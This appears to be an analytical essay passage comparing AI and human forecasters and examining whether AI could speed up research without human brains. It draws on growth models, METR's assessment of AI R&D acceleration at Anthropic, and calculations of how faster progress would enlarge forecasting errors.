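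Metaculus reports the bots' average lead in points per question, and a negative number means the Pros were ahead. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest score, −0.26. This lead is far too small to show that the Pros were better (p = 0.935). But the same p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could still have a real advantage.

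The best individual forecasters were still human. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four of them did. The Pros also scored higher than the bots on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin.

An AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which does not include the points margin. The contest had hundreds of entrants and lasted about four months. Its questions included the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

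A bot finishing first is weaker evidence than a match between teams. If five bots and five people were equally good and nobody else was in contention, a bot would win half the time. Metaculus made a similar point in its review earlier in the year, when it attributed bots' finishes both above and below top forecasters in recent Cups to noise from small samples and many comparisons. It also thought bots might soon match individual Pros.

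The Cup's scoring also rewarded persistence, because the forecasters who were closest for longest won the most points. Updating was the strongest correlate of accuracy in Mellers's data too, and a bot can check the news all day without getting tired. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

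### What a tie can hide

The bots rose from well below the Pros to about the same level, but two seasons with a gap near zero are too few to show whether the Pros have reached the ceiling. If the bots pull clearly ahead, the Pros must have been below it. If the bots stay level with the Pros for years while models keep improving at other tasks, the ceiling will become a more plausible explanation.

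A lasting tie between machine and human forecasters would also be hard to interpret, because the two are not independent. The machines are trained on human writing and instructed to follow the habits of good human forecasters, such as staying close to the status quo. Some look up human forecasts or market prices, and many human forecasters now use AI for research.

Human and AI forecasters may both tend to underestimate AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that the best of both have done so every year. It counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving, that year, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Some experts think bad luck on a single trend could explain these failures.

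Models also tend to make similar forecasts. In the venture tournament, rankings from most of the GPT-5 models correlated with each other at 0.80 to 0.97. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and averaging them removes little error. Combining Gemini with the GPT-5 Mini model raised the rank correlation only from 0.74 to 0.77, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

People and bots don't have the same information in open contests either. The forecasting company Mantic gives its system paywalled data, while some bots can't read web pages that any person can open. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a bot that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Cup question. He estimates that a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him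 a week.

The election results were public, so this advantage in information comes from overcoming a cognitive limit. The forecaster now thinks judgement matters less than he used to believe, because people often rely on it when a proper analysis would take too long. If he is right, the first human limit machines overcome in forecasting is how much a person can read.

All of this evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Even on ForecastBench, the questions that had resolved were mostly those with the nearest dates, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Transformative change hardly appears in the contests, since it seldom happens within four months. Forecasting it also involves conditional questions, such as what would happen to employment if a certain technology became cheap. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, they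 did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes that people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

### How large and how long a ten-year test would be

The Metaculus results allow a rough estimate of what such a test would need. In spring 2026, the width of the confidence interval implies that the gap between the teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points from one question to the next. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For that, the difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical error in an average. With n independent questions the standard error is 18/√n, so detecting a difference of d points takes

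n = (2.8 × 18/d)² questions.

Reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 100 questions, a 2-point difference about 640 and a 1-point difference about 2,500. The spring match had 99 shared questions, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

Ten-year questions about technology would not be independent. A surprise in AI or energy costs could affect hundreds of them in the same direction. If the results on any two questions have an average correlation of r, the squared standard error is

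18² × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding questions shrinks only the second term. Even if r is as low as 0.01, the standard error cannot fall below 1.8 points, and researchers will probably miss a gap of less than about 5 points however many questions they use. To detect a gap of 2 points, they would have to repeat the test in about seven separate decades with different trends, using 1,000 questions in each.

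A large gap would be much easier to detect. The gap between the teams varied more in mid-2025, with a standard deviation of about 42 points, but around 50 questions would still have been enough to detect a 20-point lead with the same correlation. A few hundred questions spread over many fields could therefore show within a decade whether people or machines are far better at ten-year forecasts. To measure how quickly each side loses accuracy, the organisers would also need similar questions that fall due after one, three and five years.

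Finding enough questions would take planning. The 2022 tournament on long-term risks had 169 participants, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only 38 near-term questions by mid-2025. A ten-year test started at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2036 and describe AI systems that were by then ten years old.

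Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before a past date, such as 1990, and asking it to forecast what came next. They could score its forecasts for 2000 at once, but they would have to keep every later document out of the training data. To compare the model with people, they would have to use forecasts written at the time, because people today already know what happened.

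Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop civilisations and their technologies. Researchers can return to a saved position, play the game forward many times and count how often each outcome occurs. This gives them the true probability, which nobody can know for a real event, so they can measure how far any forecaster falls short of the best possible forecast. But Freeciv's designers wrote its list of inventions in advance, so forecasters never have to foresee one that nobody has thought of.

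## The claim that progress could speed up without human brains

Machines might take over forecasting, and Vinge expected them to take over research too and speed it up. This would be a brain-independent speed-up, meaning a rise in the rate of progress that does not depend on the number, speed or training of human brains. The size of any speed-up can be measured by its pace multiplier, s, which is the number of years of progress at the old rate that fit into one calendar year at the new rate. If s is 3, ten years' worth of progress takes three years and four months.

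A high s doesn't prove that brains no longer matter. A computer lets a researcher finish in an afternoon calculations that once took months by hand, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

### Three reasons to expect faster progress

Kurzweil argues that each advance helps produce the next, whoever does the work. In the simplest version of his model, which Sandberg reviews, the speed of technology is proportional to the world's stock of knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to that speed. Knowledge therefore grows by a constant percentage each year, and the equations include no term for people. When one method runs out, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, Kurzweil expects another to replace it so that growth continues. If he is right, progress would stay on the same curve after machines took over research, and the curve would not show when the handover happened.

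Vinge expected a break in the curve. In a 1993 essay quoted by Sandberg, he compared human thought with natural selection. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because the species has to try out each solution in the world. People can try solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations much faster would make a similarly large difference. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion relies on the same idea. On this view, s should jump when research moves to machines, and progress should then depend on the speed and number of machines instead of the number of researchers.

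A third possibility is that better minds would find things that people would not find however long they worked. Evidence for this would be results that people had failed to reach with plenty of time and the same tools. Such evidence is hard to collect because a machine that is merely faster would also get there first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average improvement rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The comparison doesn't show what that person could reach in a month, so it fits both Vinge's reason and this one.

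Hanson estimated world output over the past two million years and found that three periods of steady growth fitted the record better than one continuously accelerating curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The human brain hardly changed between farming and industry, yet growth became more than a hundred times as fast. Brain speed alone therefore does not set the speed of progress, which must also depend heavily on what people know, how many of them there are and how they organise their work.

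### People in growth equations

The economist Michael Kremer put the number of people directly into an equation for technology. If A is the level of technology and L the number of people, technology grows each year by

A′ = B·L·A,

where B is a constant. Kremer assumed that larger populations contain more talented people and that new technology mostly builds on what already exists. Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of B·L, so twice as many people produce twice the growth rate.

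Kremer also assumed that better technology leads to more people, because it lets the world feed them. The two assumptions form a loop:

1. Total output is proportional to (A·L)^(1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1. Adding people without improving technology therefore lowers output per person.
2. If output per person stays at subsistence level, population can grow only as technology improves, and its percentage growth rate is (1 − α)/α times that of technology.
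3. Technology's growth rate is B·L, so the growth rate of population is also proportional to L.

A population that follows this rule grows faster the larger it gets, and would become infinite at a definite date. Kremer found that for most of history the growth rate was proportional to population size. This stopped being true around 1970. Technology kept improving, but it no longer made population growth accelerate, which broke the feedback loop.

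Trained machines could restore the loop if people could copy them. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, but once one machine has learned the work, a copy needs only hardware and electricity. Better technology would make that hardware cheaper, which would increase L, and a larger L would improve technology faster.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modelled such a speed-up in 1985. He counted people and machines as one research community, with money spent on AI adding machine researchers. With the original community, computing power per dollar doubled every four years, and the rate rose in proportion to the community's size. According to Sandberg's account of the model, the community becomes infinite in less than five years if machines have just reached roughly human ability and spending at first adds machine labour equal to the whole human community each year.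 With a tenth of the spending this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth between 21 and 22. A hundredfold budget cut makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback between community size and computing power, not from the initial spending.

No real community becomes infinite, and Sandberg treats such results as a sign that something outside the model will take over before the critical date. Hanson's model of machine labour is less extreme because he doesn't assume that technology improves faster as the economy grows. It still gives annual growth at least ten times today's, with the economy doubling in months. One reason is that factories can produce machines to meet demand, while people have to grow up. Another is Hanson's assumption that computers improve faster than other technology.

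Both models depend on machines that can replace a researcher. A machine that does only part of the job is a useful tool and may raise B, but it does not add a researcher to L.

### Why research takes more effort than it used to

The evidence is against one implication of Kremer's equation, that a constant number of researchers would keep technology growing at a constant percentage. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the semiconductor industry kept to Moore's law between 1971 and 2014 only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell 18-fold. In medicine, US regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Stricter rules for clinical trials probably explain part of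 that fall.

Research productivity is falling partly because human brains have more to learn as a field grows, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. Newcomers train for longer before they can add anything, specialise more narrowly and depend more on teams. Like forecasters, they have too little time to read everything relevant, but they face this shortage over a whole career. A machine that had already absorbed the literature, and could be copied with its knowledge intact, would largely avoid this burden.

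The other cause is that the remaining problems are harder. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He accepts that machines would cope better with large amounts of knowledge, but argues that they would face the same remaining problems. Productivity figures measure the total decline, not how much of it comes from each cause, so they aren't enough to estimate how much machines would relieve it.

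Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that even a slow decline in research productivity would severely restrain self-improving machines, because the decline would compound over many rounds of improvement. But progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the number of transistors.

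Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, give the same figure of about five for computing power per dollar. They argue that progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output, and the output can itself be used as research effort. Each doubling then supplies more than enough extra effort for the next, which arrives sooner. For AI software, their central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of mental effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50 per cent, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation. Because 1.2 is so close to the threshold of 1, the data are only weak evidence for either outcome.

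Thorstad also doubts that output would turn into research effort so easily. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. A machine with twice the computing power is therefore unlikely to be twice as good a researcher. However, it can run twice as many copies of the same researcher, and Davidson and colleagues rely partly on this. How much the extra copies achieve depends on whether the work can be divided among them.

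### The part of the work that does not speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 50 times faster and makes no difference to the other 20. The 80 days shrink to 1.6, so the project now takes 21.6 days, and it runs 100/21.6 = 4.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the time k-fold, then

s = 1/(1 − p + p/k).

Even if the 80 days were cut to zero, the other 20 would remain, so s could not exceed 5. Thorstad similarly points out that speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can make the whole algorithm at most ten times as fast.

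The 20 slow days now make up 93 per cent of the project. If people spend those days choosing experiments and checking results, the project depends on human brains more than it did before, although it runs 4.6 times as fast. Hiring quicker people would now shorten it by a much larger proportion than before.

If researchers spend the 20 days waiting for cells to grow, the delay doesn't come from the limits of human or machine intelligence. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer who doubted Vinge's impenetrable horizon, has objected to the singularity on these grounds. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing or cancer "thinkism". Living things take time to respond to a treatment, so even very clever researchers have to wait for the results of experiments. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument, and notes that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a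 drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

Kelly's objection is strongest for medicine, where waits are long and simulations are poor, and weakest for mathematics, with AI research somewhere in between. Davidson and colleagues divide AI progress into three loops with very different delays. The main delay for better software is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. Better chip designs take many months to have an effect, because factories must adopt them and print enough chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. They therefore consider it very unlikely that machines would go from human ability to superintelligence within days, as some earlier writers imagined.

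They do not think the slowest components will determine the overall speed. They argue first that the quickest loops will start earliest, and that the resulting progress can shorten the other delays. This is a fair criticism of the 100-day example, which treats the 20 slow days as fixed. If AI halved those days by designing better experiments, the project would take 11.6 days and s would be 8.6. They also argue that the slowest components contribute little to progress in AI, since training new models and improving them afterwards matter more than, for example, collecting data from the physical world. That judgement is about one industry, and it does not hold for clinical trials in drug development.

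Neither reply refutes Thorstad's strongest point, that a speed-up lasting many rounds has to overcome each new obstacle as it becomes the slowest step. Davidson and colleagues allow for this. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows and further gains depend on better chips and more factories.

### How much research AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and are about its own work. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

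Anthropic's staff also give high estimates of their own speed with AI. In March 2026 the company asked 130 employees in its research teams how much they produced with its best model compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thought somewhat too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, staff said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

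In September Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

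To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A model that overrates AI's contribution could inflate the result, and a second copy gives little protection because it would tend to make the same mistake. A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the index measures who does the tasks, not how quickly the models improve.

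Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in research, which matters more than writing code for whether progress could continue without human brains. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked each model for a better next step. A judge, also a version of Claude, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

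In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, so their result may owe more to the extra hours than to better thinking. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

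Anthropic has already run into the bottleneck predicted in the 100-day example. Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become a constraint. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue.

### Whether the results come faster

Researchers measure the pace of results by how quickly new models improve on standard tests. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines 37 such tests into one index, believes a faster trend began in early 2024. Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code at that time, so machines doing research can't be the main cause of the acceleration, at least at Anthropic. A faster trend therefore doesn't by itself show that progress depends less on people. Todd thought that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to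 cause a large acceleration.

The newest evidence points to a larger effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on tasks with clear instructions about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

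The table compares this with other estimates of s. Anthropic's own estimates come from its system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the results of METR's alternative calculations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 5.5.

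| Source of the estimate | Pace multiplier, s |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's index with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

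METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers' models is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

An s of 1.9 also depends on the scale of the index. It means the score rose 1.9 times as many points per year as before. A year at that rate equals nearly two years of earlier progress only if a point near the top of the scale is worth as much as a point lower down. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR warned that AI may be learning these faster than other work. METR added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

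METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the increase in the rate, AI alone raised s from 1 to about 1.7. If the same share applied to the estimate for all developers, AI alone would have raised s to only about 1.3.

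Other researchers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals, saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic had a commercial reason to hide the details, but it also had reasons to avoid the appearance of uncontrolled acceleration. Even with the gaps, METR's report is better evidence than the company's own figures because METR is independent.

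Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold close to what METR was trying to measure. To meet it, progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation has to be a plausible cause. In documents for its planned share sale, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks the company already meets it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but the lower end of METR's range, 1.3, would be well short of a doubling.

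The bottleneck formula predicts this gap between individual speed and overall pace. If staff really did work 12 times faster on the tasks that AI helps with, and the company as a whole moved twice as fast, then those tasks used to take about 55 per cent of the time and the remaining work now takes about 90 per cent. METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because people put little effort into answering them. Staff also told METR that research was advancing mainly with the help of AI, rather than through contributions that AI made entirely on its own. This is evidence of faster progress in one industry, but that progress still depends on human brains.

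METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not very confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment.

### How to tell whether brains still set the pace

A direct test of whether progress still depends on human brains would change the number of human researchers, hold the computing power and the AI models fixed, and see whether progress slowed. If a 10 per cent cut in staff slowed progress by 8 per cent, brains would still matter a great deal. They would matter little if neither that cut nor a deeper one made any difference. Measuring s more precisely would not settle the question, because s can rise while people remain the slowest step.

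Davidson and colleagues similarly define the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress by comparing how much the pace would rise with 1 per cent more human labour and with 1 per cent more AI labour. They count the shift as complete when the effect of AI labour exceeds nine-tenths of the effect of human labour. But people could still matter as much as machines at that point. For progress to speed up without human brains, the effect of adding people would have to fall close to zero.

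No company is likely to dismiss half of its researchers as an experiment, but economists could compare companies that have similar computing power and very different numbers of staff, or study what happens after a large team leaves. These comparisons would have to cover at least a year or two. A new model takes about three months to train, and a laboratory could work for a while from plans its former staff had made, so a shorter study might wrongly suggest that its progress didn't depend on people.

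The measure of results should also come from outside the laboratory. Evaluators could write new tests after each model finishes training, and people or physical experiments could judge the answers instead of another copy of the model. Testing Vinge's claim about technology in general would require broader evidence, such as cheaper batteries, effective drugs and working machines. These technologies would have to keep improving quickly in fields where the number of human researchers was falling.

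## How faster progress would change forecasting

If machines made technology improve s times faster, a forecast h calendar years ahead would have to cover s × h years of progress at the old rate. If s were 4, for example, forecasting technology five years ahead would be like forecasting it twenty years ahead at the old rate.

### A change of clock

The formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on technology costs gives an idea of how much accuracy this would cost. For a forecast τ years ahead, the average squared error is K²(τ + τ²/m), where K is the typical size of one year's shock and m is the number of past yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the trend. Replacing τ with s × h gives

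K²(s·h + (s·h)²/m).

This illustration is untested, since Farmer and Lafond did not apply their formula to a general speed-up. It assumes the pace changes today and then stays constant, and that the forecaster knows s. It also assumes each year's worth of progress brings the same average fall in cost as before, and shocks of the same size.

Suppose a forecaster looks five years ahead and has 20 past changes to learn from:

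1. At the old pace, 5 + 5²/20 = 6.25. The typical error is the square root of this times K, or 2.5K.
2. If s is 4, the forecast covers 20 years' worth of progress, and 20 + 20²/20 = 40. The typical error rises to about 6.3K.
3. Some shocks, such as wars and shortages of materials, may keep arriving at their usual rate per calendar year. If they all do, the first term stays at 5 while the second is still 20, and the typical error is 5K.

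*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* uses a formula in which costs depend on total production. If production starts to grow four times as fast and the yearly shocks stay the same size, this formula also gives the third figure.

For solar modules, K is 0.15 and the logarithm of the cost falls by 0.10 a year. At the old pace, the central forecast for five years ahead is 61 per cent of today's cost, with about a two-thirds chance of a figure between 42 and 88 per cent. If s is 4, the central forecast is 14 per cent and the two-thirds range is 5 to 35 per cent. The forecaster could be more confident that solar modules would become much cheaper, but less sure by how much.

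Shocks might also grow more than they do in this model. Among their 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the faster improvers also had larger shocks, though they knew of no reason to expect this beforehand. On one of their fitted curves, a technology that improves four times as fast has shocks about 2.7 times as large, whereas running the same process four times as fast only doubles the typical yearly shock. With the larger shocks, the error in the example would be about 7.5K. But this pattern comes from comparing different technologies, such as DNA sequencing and gas cookers, which differ in many ways besides speed. The pattern may not hold when a single technology speeds up.

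A planner who can tolerate an error of 2.5K could look five years ahead at the old pace. If s is 4, that horizon shrinks to 15 months, or to about two years and three months if shocks follow the calendar. But if the speed-up is known, forecasts of when something will happen would become more accurate in calendar terms. A forecaster could expect an invention that was 5 to 20 years away at the old pace to arrive between 15 months and five years from now.

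### Forecasting the pace as well as the path

Nobody would know in advance the factor s by which progress would speed up. If s could be anything from 1 to 4, the same invention might arrive anywhere from 15 months to 20 years from now, a wider range than if progress had stayed slow.

For costs, the extra error is the mistake in s, times the number of years, times the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. Suppose a forecaster expects s to be 2 and is typically wrong by 0.5. That would be fairly good, since METR's plausible range for one AI company ran from 1.3 to 3. The table shows typical errors in the logarithm of the cost five years ahead, using Farmer and Lafond's values for two technologies and again assuming 20 past changes. The two sources of error are independent, so the square of the total error is the sum of their squares.

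| | Solar modules | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in log cost | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Error from shocks and an uncertain trend | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Error from not knowing the pace | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Both together | 0.63 | 1.56 |

Uncertainty about the pace of progress adds little error to forecasts for solar modules, but it is the main source of error for transistors, raising the typical error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 4.7. The effect is larger for transistors because their costs fell steeply relative to the size of their shocks. That steadiness made their costs easy to forecast as long as the pace didn't change, so an unknown speed-up would add the most error to some of the forecasts people now trust most.

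The error from misjudging the pace also grows in proportion to the horizon, so looking twice as far ahead doubles it, while the error from future shocks grows by only about 40 per cent. If the pace keeps changing, errors could grow faster still. Farmer and Lafond noted that it is easy to build plausible models with a changing trend in which the squared error grows faster than the square of the horizon. They did not need such a model to explain their hindcasts. Trends in their data sometimes broke, but the breaks were too small and too rare to prevent useful forecasts. A general speed-up, however, would bend many trends in the same direction at once, so averaging across technologies would not cancel out the errors.

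Even the present pace can be hard to establish. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, uses a simple model of how much AI speeds up programming at the leading AI companies. In the model, programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, and u − 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that u was 2 and that u − 1 was doubling every five months. He thought AI would be an "automated coder" when u reached about 20, meaning that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. At that rate, u would rise from 2 to 20 after log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings of u − 1, or about 21 months.

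The evidence he considered put u between 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, and the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported. The same calculation gives 13 months if u was already 4 and 44 months if it was 1.04. Uncertainty about the current pace of progress therefore shifts the date by more than two and a half years, even if everyone agrees on the growth rate and the end point.

Forecasts can also change the pace of progress. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a target for the whole semiconductor industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't stay close to the curve. A forecast of rapid progress in AI may similarly attract investment that speeds it up, or alarm governments into slowing it down. Forecasters therefore also have to predict how people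 will react to their forecasts.

### Less time to learn from mistakes

Forecasters improve by finding out where they went wrong. It takes about 100 resolved questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. In the Good Judgment Project, that took about nine months. If progress becomes four times as fast (s = 4), nine months will cover three years' worth of progress at the old rate. The technology in the questions may then be several generations old by the time the organisers can identify the skilled forecasters.

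Questions with shorter deadlines would restore some of the feedback. If progress were four times as fast, a three-month question would cover as much progress as a one-year question does now, so forecasters could get as much practice for the same amount of progress. But people would have to write, answer and score the questions four times as fast, and some answers would still take as long to arrive as they do now. Governments publish many statistics once a year, and a drug trial may need years of observation.

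Keeping up with AI through annual reviews is already hard. The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* asked people to forecast a year of developments. A yearly survey gives useful feedback at the present pace, but if progress were four times as fast (s = 4), each round would cover what used to be four years of progress. Sarma and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates that autumn because AI was advancing too fast for its yearly schedule. While they were writing their own report, four companies released major new models within 25 days.

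Some forecasters learn more from feedback than others. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still too cautious. The superforecasters may have relied more on how slowly things usually change, which works well for most political questions.

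A speed-up would also make that kind of base rate doubtful, because past records come from a period when human brains limited progress. Robin Hanson's estimates of world output cover two million years but contain only two large jumps in the growth rate, far too few to estimate how often such jumps happen or how large the next one would be. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* shows that forecasters can estimate the effect of production on cost more precisely if production grew at very different rates in the past. Production grew smoothly in most of the paper's data, so these cost records contain little evidence of how costs respond when the pace changes.

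Forecasters could throw away the old records and learn only from the new period. They would then measure the faster trend directly and wouldn't need to know s. If the new pace has lasted t years, the squared error in the change-of-clock model becomes

s·K²(h + h²/t).

With s = 4 and two years of new data, the typical error five years ahead is 8.4K. After five years of new data it falls to 6.3K, the same as for a forecaster who kept the 20 old changes and knew s exactly. The new trend would have to stay constant for those five years, during which 20 years' worth of progress at the old rate would have taken place.

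### When forecasters speed up too

How a speed-up looks depends on whether the observer speeds up too. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) compared people watching a speed-up from outside with software minds inside it. If the software minds and their surroundings sped up by the same factor, they would notice no change in their own lives, but the rest of the world would seem to them to have slowed down.

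People outside would have the opposite experience. Hutter, a computer scientist, thought they might for a while record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind. Suppose s is 4 and people can follow developments only at the old rate. After two years, eight years' worth of progress has taken place, and they have worked through two years' worth. They are studying events that are 18 months old, so they have to forecast even what is happening now. Hutter expected that recording everything would eventually become impossible, but that people could still monitor coarse statistics.

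How much thinking forecasters can do about each change depends on how fast they work relative to the pace of progress. If progress runs four times as fast and forecasters, with the help of machines, also work four times as fast, they can think about each change as much as before. If they work only twice as fast, they can do half as much thinking per change. Hutter pointed out that speeding up an agent's surroundings is equivalent to slowing down the agent. He thought this wouldn't necessarily make the agent's decisions worse, because it would also receive more information before each one, just as a person gets more done when slow colleagues start to answer promptly. But the benefit ends when information arrives faster than the agent can use it.

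Extra thinking time helps with cognitive limits and with public information that nobody has had time to read, but not with shocks that no available evidence reveals. In the change-of-clock formula, the error five years ahead is the same whether the forecaster spends a minute or a month on the forecast. The error shrinks only if people can plan over shorter periods. An electricity company that needs five years to build a power station must still forecast demand five calendar years ahead. If faster construction cut the building time to 15 months, the company would need to forecast only five years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the typical error would return to 2.5K.

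Machines may well produce forecasts fast enough, since the best already forecast about as accurately as skilled people on short-range questions. But the people who use these forecasts would still read at human speed, so they could easily take in the probabilities but not all the reasons behind them. If a system wrote 1,000 explanations a day, each 2,000 words long, a person reading for eight hours at 230 words a minute could get through about 55 of them.

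People could read a random sample of the forecasts and judge the rest by their scores. Scoring resembles Hutter's coarse statistics, because people can count how often events given a 70 per cent chance happened without following the arguments. But forecasts can be scored only after the events, and a good record in one period might not carry over to a period of faster progress. A second machine could check the reasoning immediately, though it might make the same mistakes as the first. Investigations by people also take time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 12 weeks from its first day to publication. If the company was improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, the models improved as much in that time as they would have in 24 weeks at the earlier rate.

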